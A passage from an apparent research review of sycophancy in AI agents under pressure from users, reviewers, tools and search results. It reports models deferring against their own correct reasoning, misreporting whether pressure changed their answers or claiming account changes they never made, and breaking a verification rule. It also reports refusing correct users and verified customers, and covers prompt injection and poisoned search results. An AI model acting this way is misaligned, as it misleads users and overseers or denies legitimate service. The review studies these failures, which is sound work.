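| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |

The factual figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model got wrong from the start. Conversations stop at the first collapse, so a model that would have recovered a turn later still counts as failing. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every reply, and it agreed with a human on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

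These results look very different from those of Basta and colleagues, whose users escalated without offering any argument. Adaptation seems to be the main reason. By the fifth turn, DeepSeek had collapsed in 20% of conversations with a fixed script and 50% of those with the adaptive user. The model's position became less firm after 44% of emotional appeals, the highest rate for any tactic, compared with 20% of appeals to logic. However, the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have turned to emotion once a model was already wavering. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of five models that handle images as well as text, also finds that a tactic's effect depends on timing, with claimed authority more effective than social pressure in a single exchange but less effective over repeated ones.

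### What the reasoning shows and what agents report

When an agent gives in to a user, its written reasoning often still supports its original answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under eight turns of pressure. The stronger models most often failed by reasoning correctly throughout and then giving a wrong final answer. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning at the moment of collapse. On false factual assumptions, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of Gemini's and DeepSeek's collapses and in half of Claude Sonnet 5's. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply.

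Tang and colleagues conclude that the models choose to please the user. If they do, a model should yield less when the user can't see its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested this by telling four models that either the user or only an independent grader would read the reply. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against Tang and colleagues' explanation when the user makes a single false claim about a multiple-choice question, but a wish to end an argument could still matter after twenty turns. A correct fact in the reasoning also doesn't show that the model still accepted that fact, since the model may have mentioned it only to dismiss it.

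Agents do not reliably report whether a user's message changed their answer. When Basta and colleagues asked them after each conversation, five models denied it after no more than 9% of their concessions to assertion, authority or repetition. Ministral 14B and 8B denied it after 16% and 31% of such concessions to a wrong user. An agent also gives a false explanation if it drops a right answer and attributes the change to a mistake it found in its own working. However, human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify these explanations, and some models, especially Llama, misunderstood which message the question was about.

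### Refusing a correct user

The GPT-6 models also resisted correct challenges. Luna Pro rejected 60% of them under plain assertion. If it had conceded as readily as it did under repetition, its final answers would have been right more often whenever more than about 30% of objections were correct. Luna Pro was wrong on only 11% of the questions it answered consistently. Its caution would therefore suit users who object at random, but users who object mainly when they have noticed an error need an agent that is easier to correct.

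Basta and colleagues tried to improve discrimination with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It tells the agent to treat insistence, claimed expertise and consensus as reasons to recheck an answer, but to change it only if the recheck or a specific argument supports the change. The table shows the results when users claimed authority.

| Model | Concedes to wrong user: before → after | Concedes to right user: before → after | d': before → after |
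|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% → 1% | 61% → 32% | 1.75 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% → 11% | 99% → 38% | unreliable → 0.93 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% → 78% | 88% → 87% | 0.84 → 0.33 |

The instruction mostly made GPT-6 Luna and Llama harder to persuade, whether or not the user was right. Its only reliable improvement over both the ordinary prompt and a simple warning against agreeing with the user was for Llama under citation pressure, where concessions to wrong users fell from 96% to 70% while concessions to right users stayed above 96%.

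This was a hard test for the instruction because no user in the experiment offered an argument that the agent could check. The instruction also tells the agent to ask for reasons, but the scripted users never answered such questions. The instruction might work better with users who can explain why they disagree.

Other ways of reducing deference also make models less likely to accept valid corrections. Lee added a direction to Qwen3-4B's activations that stopped it from abandoning right answers when it had to reply without reasoning. Harmful flips fell from 6.1% to zero, but useful ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that older models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections.

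*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that, among current models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a reliable source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of these cases, so Opus 5 must have rejected many correct suggestions. Sonnet 5 showed no better judgement, because it accepted almost every wrong suggestion too. Prompts that warned only about the user also made both models less likely to accept suggestions from reliable sources.

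### From answers to actions

Agents that abandon correct answers do not necessarily take forbidden actions. In their second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, which the policy allowed only if the system reported a valid verification code. The user then claimed authority, cited a source, appealed to consensus or repeated the request.

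| Model | Changed email with no verification | Changed email after an invalid code | Refused a verified user | Reported a change it had not made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2.5% | 0% | 50.4% | 20.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12.9% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 0% |

Llama gave up at least 96% of its right answers under every kind of pressure in the first experiment, but it never broke the policy. Ministral 3B did break it, mainly when the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B mostly failed by refusing people who had proved who they were, or by telling them it had made a change when it hadn't. A test that counted only unauthorised changes would miss these failures.

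The support task was easier in that the agent did not have to decide whether the user was telling the truth. The prompt stated the rule and told the agent that the verification result was authoritative and that the agent could not override it. The results therefore show that most of the models can follow a clear rule under pressure in one invented scenario, but they provide little evidence about actions that depend on the agent's own judgement.

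### Misleading advice during a task

Many tasks have no such rule, and the user's mistake takes the form of advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around the "XY problem", in which someone asks about an attempted solution instead of the underlying problem. It adds a plausible but wrong suggestion, usually beginning "I think", to tasks from six existing benchmarks, without changing the tasks or their scoring. For most benchmarks, a model that could see the correct solution wrote the suggestion. For customer service, the researchers wrote the suggestions and a simulated user made them during the conversation. The table gives scores without and with the bad advice.

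| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 89 → 79 | 89 → 69 | 89 → 66 | 86 → 54 | 91 → 67 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 90 → 76 | 81 → 64 | 77 → 69 | 78 → 71 | 80 → 71 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer coding tasks) | 71 → 60 | 58 → 48 | 54 → 37 | 54 → 43 | 62 → 63 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 68 → 62 | 77 → 58 | 67 → 36 | 69 → 45 | 67 → 54 |
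| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 46 → 42 | 45 → 38 | 47 → 42 | 44 → 39 | 52 → 49 |
| MCP-Atlas (research with tools) | 80 → 75 | 78 → 62 | 80 → 59 | 83 → 68 | 67 → 55 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 cases. When given the advice, each agent failed between a quarter and a half of the Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved without advice. That share somewhat overstates the harm, because agents don't always solve the same task twice. Comparisons between models are also rough, because different models wrote the advice on some benchmarks.

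In customer service, an agent can score lower without having believed the user. One simulated customer wanted to change some T-shirts in an order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro cancelled it and refunded $2,772. The agent's mistake was cancelling the order without pointing out that this wouldn't get the customer the purple T-shirts. The cancellation was not in itself deference, because a customer has the authority to cancel an order.

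Wu and colleagues used another model to find where agents accepted or rejected the bad advice. When agents accepted it, the run almost always failed, and they usually accepted it early. In successful runs, agents either spotted the flaw at once or came to disagree as tool results accumulated. Runs with bad advice were not longer on average than runs without it, so the agents that failed did not simply run out of steps.

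When agents accepted the advice, they most often treated it as fact without examining it, in 54% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced doubts but complied anyway in 19% of cases, more often than the other models. Agents cited the user's right to decide in only 2% to 10% of cases.

Some agents also lost track of where the idea came from. In one coding task, the user suggested that a login form was failing to clean up usernames. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". In the two Gemini models that Wu and colleagues examined, the share of first-person claims matching the misleading suggestion more than doubled when the prompt contained it. The comparison with runs without the suggestion matters because an agent sometimes has the same wrong idea unprompted. "I thought" may just be a habit of phrasing, but it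 can do harm if the agent at a later step, or another agent reading its notes, mistakes the user's guess for the agent's own conclusion.

In the customer-service tasks, agents recognised the problem in their private reasoning in 92% of runs on average. But the three Gemini models never told the user about it in 23% to 34% of the runs where they recognised it. A more insistent user, who demanded a full explanation before accepting a better solution, lowered scores further by less than five percentage points of the original score in each of the three service areas. As in the experiments of Basta and colleagues, the first suggestion caused most of the harm.

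A general warning about the XY problem helped on some benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 47% of its original score to 18% and eliminated Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss. On SWE-bench Verified, it made almost no difference for either model. Wu and colleagues added only bad advice, so they could not tell whether the warning also makes agents ignore good advice, as one would expect from the evidence-gated instruction.

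### What a test result adds

Agents with tools can recover from bad advice even after they accept it. On SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues told two agents that they must follow the user's suggestion exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50% of the tasks, down from 69% when it was free to ignore the suggestion, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 61%, down from 71%. Wu and colleagues credit this to the agents running tests, seeing the suggested fix fail and trying something else. Some suggestions may also have been harmless enough that the agents could follow them and still fix the bug.

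A test can provide evidence that more conversation can't. If a user will object whatever the agent replies, another objection without new reasons is equally likely whether the agent is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change the agent's confidence. A test result can, because it depends on the code. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user has found the cause of a bug, and that a fix based on the right cause passes the test 95% of the time, while a fix based on the wrong one passes 20% of the time. The agent should then be 95% sure that the user was right if the test passes, and only 20% sure if it fails. Because the result can support or contradict the user, a test can help the agent tell when the user is right instead of merely making the agent more stubborn.

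Access to tools doesn't guarantee this. The agents on Terminal-Bench could run commands throughout, and some of them still had the largest losses in the study. Tools help only if the agent uses them to run a check that the user's suggestion could fail, and then acts on the result.

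## When a reviewer disagrees, and when the reviewer is challenged

Many agents also receive criticism from a reviewer, which may be a person or a second model. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Charoenwet et al., 2026) cites a sample of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer. Developers rejected 56.3% of them.

A review comment can be true and still call for no change, because the developer has the authority to decide what the code should look like. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) sorts 17,500 rejected CodeRabbit comments by the developers' reasons. In 24% of cases the developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose, and in 18% preferred a different style. Other comments are wrong. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) counts 63 discussions in which an agent's review comment was factually wrong or flagged a problem that did not exist, and 114 in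 which developers accepted the comment. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models often judge correct code as failing its stated requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

### Mistaken criticism of correct work

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, gave mistaken criticism to five Gemini models. He counted a false reversal when the criticism led the agent to break something correct. He also tested a remedy in which the agent writes a private list of its main claims before it reads any feedback, noting its evidence and confidence for each. The table shows false reversals without and with this list.

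| Work under review | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4.0 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patches (SWE-Together) | 28% → 0% | 23% → 0.2% | 13% → 0% | 13% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Code patches (SWE-Interact) | 9% → 0% | 15% → 0% | 13% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| Professional reports | 93% → 7% | 100% → 33% | 53% → 13% | 27% → 0% | 0% → 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 70% → 15% | 66% → 23% | 35% → 13% | 20% → 6% | 8% → 6% |

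The figures for reports come from only 20 scenarios, so a single case can move them by about seven points.

The agent's response to a complaint depends on its recorded confidence and on how specific the complaint is. If it was confident, it keeps the work after a vague complaint and asks which case failed. After a specific complaint, it checks the reported failure and changes the work only if it finds an error. If it was unsure, it asks a question when the complaint is vague and fixes the named part when the complaint is specific. In one example, an agent's code passed all 153 tests, and the user complained without naming a failing case. The ordinary agent rewrote the code and broke three tests, while the agent with the list kept the code and asked for the failing case.

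Agents have to write the list before they read the complaint. Bui found that writing the same list afterward recovered very little of the benefit. A bare complaint had already lowered the agents' confidence as much on correct work as on incorrect work. Telling agents to be stubborn reduced false reversals only by making them reject valid hints too.

Bui presents the list as a way around that trade-off, but his results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the list only partly avoids it. Gemini 3.8 Flash made far fewer false reversals with the list, yet its final accuracy stayed at 58.8%. If both figures cover the same questions, it must also have accepted fewer valid corrections. Writing the list can also commit an agent to an unfinished draft too early. For coding sessions with several rounds of feedback, Bui therefore had agents write the list only when their overall confidence was below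 0.9. These agents fixed more real bugs than ordinary agents did.

### Vague requests and out-of-date bug reports

Some feedback gives the agent nothing to check. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code ten times to refactor code (tidy it up without changing what it does), without saying what to change or why. The code was already clean, and most of the improvement in quality came in the first round. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns (15%). Some rewrote the equivalent of 31 times the original code before they first stopped, and some started again after declaring the work finished. This shows poor judgement about when to stop, but not necessarily deference, since an agent can refactor on request without believing that the code is bad.

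An out-of-date bug report does make a factual claim. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), the experimenters fixed a bug and then gave agents the original report. The agents edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5 did best, submitting no change in 40% of runs.

Reproducing the bug would have settled the matter. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks that needed no change and found that telling them to reproduce the issue first prevented some unnecessary changes. But the same instruction made agents stop too soon when an earlier patch had fixed only part of the bug. The agents seem to have checked whether the reported symptom still appeared, not whether the whole report was out of date.

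### When accurate warnings lower success

A critic that is usually right can still make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as a critic to predict from each step whether an agent would fail. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a failing case as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or warned it that failure was likely, in both cases without explaining what was wrong.

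On multi-step questions from HotPotQA, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7's rate fell from 70% to 67% at worst, and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 50%. Undoing the last action lowered MiniMax's success almost as much as the warning did, so the wording of the warning can't fully explain the drop.

Vasudev and colleagues give a formula for the net effect. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

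change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the critic helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). This is Lee's break-even point for user challenges, expressed in failures instead of right answers. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of tasks for the critic to help. It failed 89%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, and the best intervention in the pilot gained 4.7. A developer can measure these rates on a few dozen tasks before switching a reviewer on.

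### The same mistake under different roles

An agent can also review its own work. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether it matters which message role a mistake appears under. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers let a model solve a problem, then inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into its reasoning as a new thought.
2. They let it continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it did not correct the claim.
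3. They repeated the claim, byte for byte, as a user message, as a calculator's response or as a memory entry inside a system message. In the comparison condition it stayed only in the model's own thought.
4. They ended every version with the same instruction to audit the reasoning so far and name any wrong intermediate result.

Another model then judged whether the reply explicitly said the claim was wrong. The table shows how often replies did so, with 30 problems in each row.

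| Model and task | Own thought | User message | Tool response | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 30% | 97% | no tool role | 97% |
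| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, maths | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

At least one outside role significantly raised flagging in 10 of the 12 rows. The two exceptions, GPT-OSS and the multiple-choice puzzles, already had high flagging rates when the claim was in the model's own thought. Starting the user message with "Wait" did not help in most cases.

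Repeating the claim does not fully explain the increase. When Chen and colleagues repeated it inside Qwen2.5's own thought, flagging rose only from 17% to 23%. Warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors produced rates between 0% and 23%. The role also explains only part of the increase. Putting the claim in plain brackets, with no role, raised the rate to 33%. A system message with a nonsense label in place of "memory" reached 30%, no higher than the brackets, while the label "retrieved" reached 63%. Much of the effect therefore came from the word used as a label.

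The models' final answers did not improve significantly. When the claim appeared only in their own thought, Qwen2.5 still reached the right answer in 77% of cases and Llama in 70%, usually by redoing the calculation without comment. With the memory entry, the figures were 80% and 57%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but did not treat a passage in their own reasoning as something to explicitly identify and reject. The experiment supports this for the problems they selected, but it doesn't show that relabelling makes agents better at solving problems.

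It also doesn't show that the models got better at telling correct claims from wrong ones, because every repeated claim was wrong. A model that rejected any statement singled out just before an audit would have scored 100%. The researchers wrote the errors, so they weren't quite the models' own mistakes. The models are also fairly old, and in a small check DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, flagged the error every time under every role.

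In the reverse test, Chen and colleagues used problems that the models had solved correctly and counted how often the models adopted the wrong claim. In maths, Qwen2.5 adopted it about 83% of the time when it was presented as the model's own thought, and at most 3% of the time when it came from any outside role. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised that 3% to 70%. The low default rate is surprising beside Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" experiments, but a model can check 5 × 16 by recalculating it, which it can't do for the planet a moon orbits.

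### Rebuttals to an evaluator

A reviewer may face an objection after giving its verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement to a model. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers, with the first model right about half the time. In one version, a user replied to the first model with the second model's answer. In the other, the first model judged both answers side by side.

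The table shows averages across eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Net correction is the useful flip rate minus the harmful flip rate. The values of d' and c are rough because they are calculated from the average rates.

| How the other answer appears | Adopted when the first answer was right | Adopted when it was wrong | Net correction (points) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
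| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 24.6 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| User rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21.1 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| User rebuttal with the answer only | 16% | 32% | 15.2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 43% | 65% | 22.0 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17.1 | 0.77 | −1.08 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a rebuttal than when they judged both answers side by side. GPT-4o mini adopted it more often when judging side by side. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80% of its right answers after a full rebuttal, but 43% as a judge. Full reasoning persuaded the models more than an answer alone in the same formal style, even when the reasoning was wrong.

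The bluntest challenge gave no reasoning and produced the most concessions. It mostly made the models much readier to concede. They were no worse at telling right from wrong, since their d' was no lower than under the other challenges. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the dispute to the model as a comparison in a new session. This suits a disputed code review because the new session does not show which answer the model gave first.

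### Expert notes, invented references and other labels

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such pressure affects judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files. Four models judged whether another agent had completed its task. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts, then repeated the judging with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. They used automatic checks to determine whether the agent had actually completed the task.

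The false note overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, and up to 40% of them. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run because the expert had failed it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

Brown and colleagues then varied the note for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Notes that asserted an error had far more effect than notes that asked the judge to check for one. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the most influence and those attributed to an earlier LLM judge the least, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text. In four of the five sets, it was easier to make judges reject correct work than approve faulty work.

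In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful flips, the judge investigated correctly and stated the right conclusion, then overrode it to agree with the expert. These judges also flipped more often when they investigated for longer. The correlation is weak, at about 0.2, and difficult cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn.

The note left out which requirement the agent had missed, so a judge that had already checked the requirements itself had little reason to change its verdict. Simple warnings reduced the harmful verdict changes but also made judges reject notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

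The evidence on invented references is more mixed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests authority bias by attaching an invented book citation. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), stuffing answers with references did not persuade GPT-4o mini, which often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score. In a later benchmark, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* by Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), both real and invented citations raised error rates in all seven models. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. The largest increase, 3 to 22 percentage points, came when an invented citation accompanied a true claim.

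Some tests of this bias change too much at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a model to add fake studies and academic jargon to wrong answers and to make right answers more casual and hesitant, so a judge that picks the wrong answer may be responding to either change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) runs a cleaner test by swapping only the labels on pairs of answers. It finds that judges favour answers labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model, and both over answers of unknown origin. They also favour answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. For GPT-4o on one dataset, swapping the dates shifted 16% of verdicts.

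### One truthful advocate and one false one

Counting overturned verdicts treats a hesitant mistake like a confident one. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, propose a measure that separates them. One model explains the true answer to a question in neutral language. Another argues forcefully for a false answer. A judge reads each statement once, picks one and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The Confidence-Weighted Persuasion Override Rate (CW-POR) counts each verdict in proportion to the judge's confidence:

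CW-POR = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

Confidence is the judge's own rating multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Suppose a judge gets three of ten questions wrong, so its override rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.5 when right, its CW-POR is 2.7 ÷ 6.2, or 44%. If its confidence is 0.4 when wrong and 0.8 when right, its CW-POR is 1.2 ÷ 6.8, or 18%. A CW-POR above the override rate means the judge is more confident in its errors than in its correct verdicts.

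Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and let the advocates write between 30 and 300 words. For most models, CW-POR was lowest at 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, it rose again for some models, such as Mistral 7B, and stayed fairly low for Phi-4. Most models had a higher CW-POR on ordinary questions than on questions designed to mislead. Judges were usually less confident when they were wrong, but Phi-4 still stated fairly high confidence.

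The results do not show how much of the error was due to persuasion. The false answers were common misconceptions, which the judge might have chosen without reading any argument. The true answer was also always presented in neutral language and the false one in emotional language. A test with the styles swapped would show whether the judge chooses a true answer presented in emotional language as often as it chose the false one.

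### Rerunning the test in the coding example

In the coding example, the reviewer says that file A is fine, and the agent can rerun the test that failed there. The agent would learn only that the log is up to date, because the test would fail at the same line whether A contains the bug or B passes A a bad value.

A more useful objection would be, "A fails only because B passes it an empty list. Call the function in A with a normal list and it will work." Suppose this call succeeds 95% of the time if the bug is in B, and 10% of the time if the bug is in A. The agent starts 80% sure that the bug is in A. Assuming the reviewer has not already run the same check, Bayes' rule gives the following confidence that the bug is in A.

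| Reviewer | Before the call | If the call succeeds | If the call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer's verdict | 80% | 30% | 99% |
| Verdicts right 75% of the time | 57% | 12% | 96% |
| Senior reviewer, right 85% of the time | 41% | 7% | 93% |

Before the call, the more senior reviewer makes a difference of 16 points, enough to change which file the agent blames. After the call, the difference is at most 5 points, and the agent reaches the same conclusion with either reviewer. If the reviewer had run the check before commenting, its verdict would add even less once the agent had seen the result.

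The reviewer should treat the agent's reply the same way. If the agent reports that the direct call failed and includes the command, the reviewer can repeat the call and withdraw its comment if it fails again. If the agent replies only that it is sure, the reviewer has learned little. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) gives a small example of a loop built on this principle. A reviewer agent suggested a correction that introduced a new error, the next run of the program exposed it, and the agents eventually produced a working version.

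## When a tool result or retrieved document disagrees

The coding agent can settle its dispute with the reviewer by running the program, if its tools work. But tools break, and web pages can be out of date or false. When a result contradicts what its model learned in training, the agent has to decide which to doubt.

### Memory against a tool

When a tool result or retrieved document contradicts a model's memory, neither source is always the right one to believe. For example, a model's training ends before anyone uses it, so its memory can't supply today's date. Suppose the agent considers 700 dates equally likely and the system clock is right 99% of the time. If a faulty clock is equally likely to show any wrong date, the agent should be 99% sure of whatever date the clock gives.

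Now suppose a calculator returns 112 for 17 × 6. The agent gets such sums right 9,999 times in 10,000, and the calculator is right 999 times in 1,000. If their errors are independent and one of the two is right, the odds that it is the agent are

(0.9999 × 0.001) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 10 to 1

The agent should answer 102. For the product of two eight-digit numbers, which the agent might get right only 60% of the time, the odds would favour the calculator by more than 600 to 1. But after seeing 112, the agent has reason to think that this calculator is less reliable than most. It should therefore test the calculator on other sums before using it for the larger multiplication.

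Whether an agent should believe a web page over its own memory depends largely on whether the fact could have changed since training. A recent page about who runs a company should usually override memory, while a page with an unusual boiling point for water should not. Some conflicts are only apparent. In an example from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), pages report different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, from different dates, and each number may have been right at the time.

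If a page also contains a hidden instruction, such as a line telling the agent to forward the user's emails, the agent should ignore it even if every fact on the page is true, because instructions in tool results carry no authority.

### Tools that fail without an error message

A tool that crashes usually returns an error message, but a tool can also fail silently by returning a wrong value that looks normal. The agent can notice a silent failure only if it has some expectation of the right value, which it often does. For example, an agent that can't multiply two eight-digit numbers can still check that the product has 15 or 16 digits, and that it ends in 2 if the numbers end in 3 and 4. Other warning signs are a percentage above 100 where that is impossible, or an output that stays the same when the input changes.

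The agent can also test the tool on questions it can already answer. Suppose 2% of calculators are broken, and a broken one gives a wrong result half the time at random. If a calculator gets three known sums right, the chance that it is broken falls from 2% to about 0.25%. This check would miss a calculator that fails only on large numbers, so the test questions should resemble the one the agent needs answered.

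Agents may not check evidence for errors unless asked. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, models almost always found an impossible confidence interval when asked to review it, but seldom questioned it otherwise. The interval came from a colleague's message, and models may treat a tool's output differently.

*Trust No Tool* (2026) addresses the harder case of a tool with a hidden trigger that makes it harmful. It turns 1,753 existing tasks into 7,012 variants and pairs each malicious version with a safe one that looks almost the same. They differ in whether the final action is safe in its context, so checking whether an output looks plausible would not be enough to tell them apart. The safe versions can also show whether an agent refuses harmless tools.

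### Where trust enters a search

When an agent searches for an answer, it makes several decisions about trust before it compares any claims:

1. It writes a query, and the wording affects which pages come back.
2. The search engine ranks the results.
3. The agent chooses which pages to open, usually from a title, a short extract and a web address.
4. It compares what it has read and either searches again or stops.
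5. It writes an answer and may state how confident it is.

A mistake in the early steps can leave an agent with one-sided evidence that it then reports accurately. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that every citation in a report may support its sentence while the report as a whole conflicts with the available evidence. An early document that supports one conclusion can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more results that support it and stop before finding any evidence against it.

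One test of the effect of ranking used 200 questions from systematic reviews and 3,169 studies, about 16 per question. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, ran four rounds of searches. When supporting studies were ranked first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24, although the available studies were the same. Some change is unavoidable when an agent reads only a few of the studies, but a reader of the final report would not know that the order had mattered.

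A small example shows how this bias arises. Suppose there are two supporting studies, each scoring 1, and two opposing studies, each scoring −1, so the true average is 0. An agent that leans towards the claim opens one study per search, choosing each supporting study with a probability of 0.4 and each opposing study with a probability of 0.1. Over many searches, the average score it reads is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

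To remove the bias, an auditor can multiply each score by

1 ÷ (number of studies × probability of opening that study)

A supporting study then has a weight of 0.625 and an opposing one a weight of 2.5, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0. Xiao and colleagues' full method also predicts the scores of unread studies and corrects for searches that stop early. On the review questions, it reduced the effect of ranking by 39% and the average error by 9%, compared with averaging the studies read. The method needs a fixed set of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one. A company may have both for its own archive, but nobody has them for the open web.

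### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether ranking can also lead agents to wrong answers. They used GPT-5 to create four artificial internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about invented laws, organisations and events. They designed 43% of the sites to have low credibility. They also asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and dropped any it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions. This was meant to exclude questions a model could answer from memory, so that the experiment tests conflicts between pages rather than between a page and memory.

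Each agent had a search tool that returned ten results and another tool that opened an article, and it had up to 100 rounds of tool use. The prompt warned that some sources were unreliable and told the agent to compare several where possible. In half of the runs, Shah and Ozgur placed one false article, written for that question's topic, at the top of the first set of results and left the true articles available below it.

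One question was about the maximum penalty, under an invented law, for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in regulated financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article, on a low-credibility site, gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and called $2.5 million a common mistake.

Each model answered every question ten times with the false article and ten times without it. The table shows how often it was right.

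| Model | Without the false article | With the false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two models could hardly do the task, so their results don't show what effect the false article had. The other four lost between 23 and 47 percentage points. They also remained highly confident when they were wrong, so their stated confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy.

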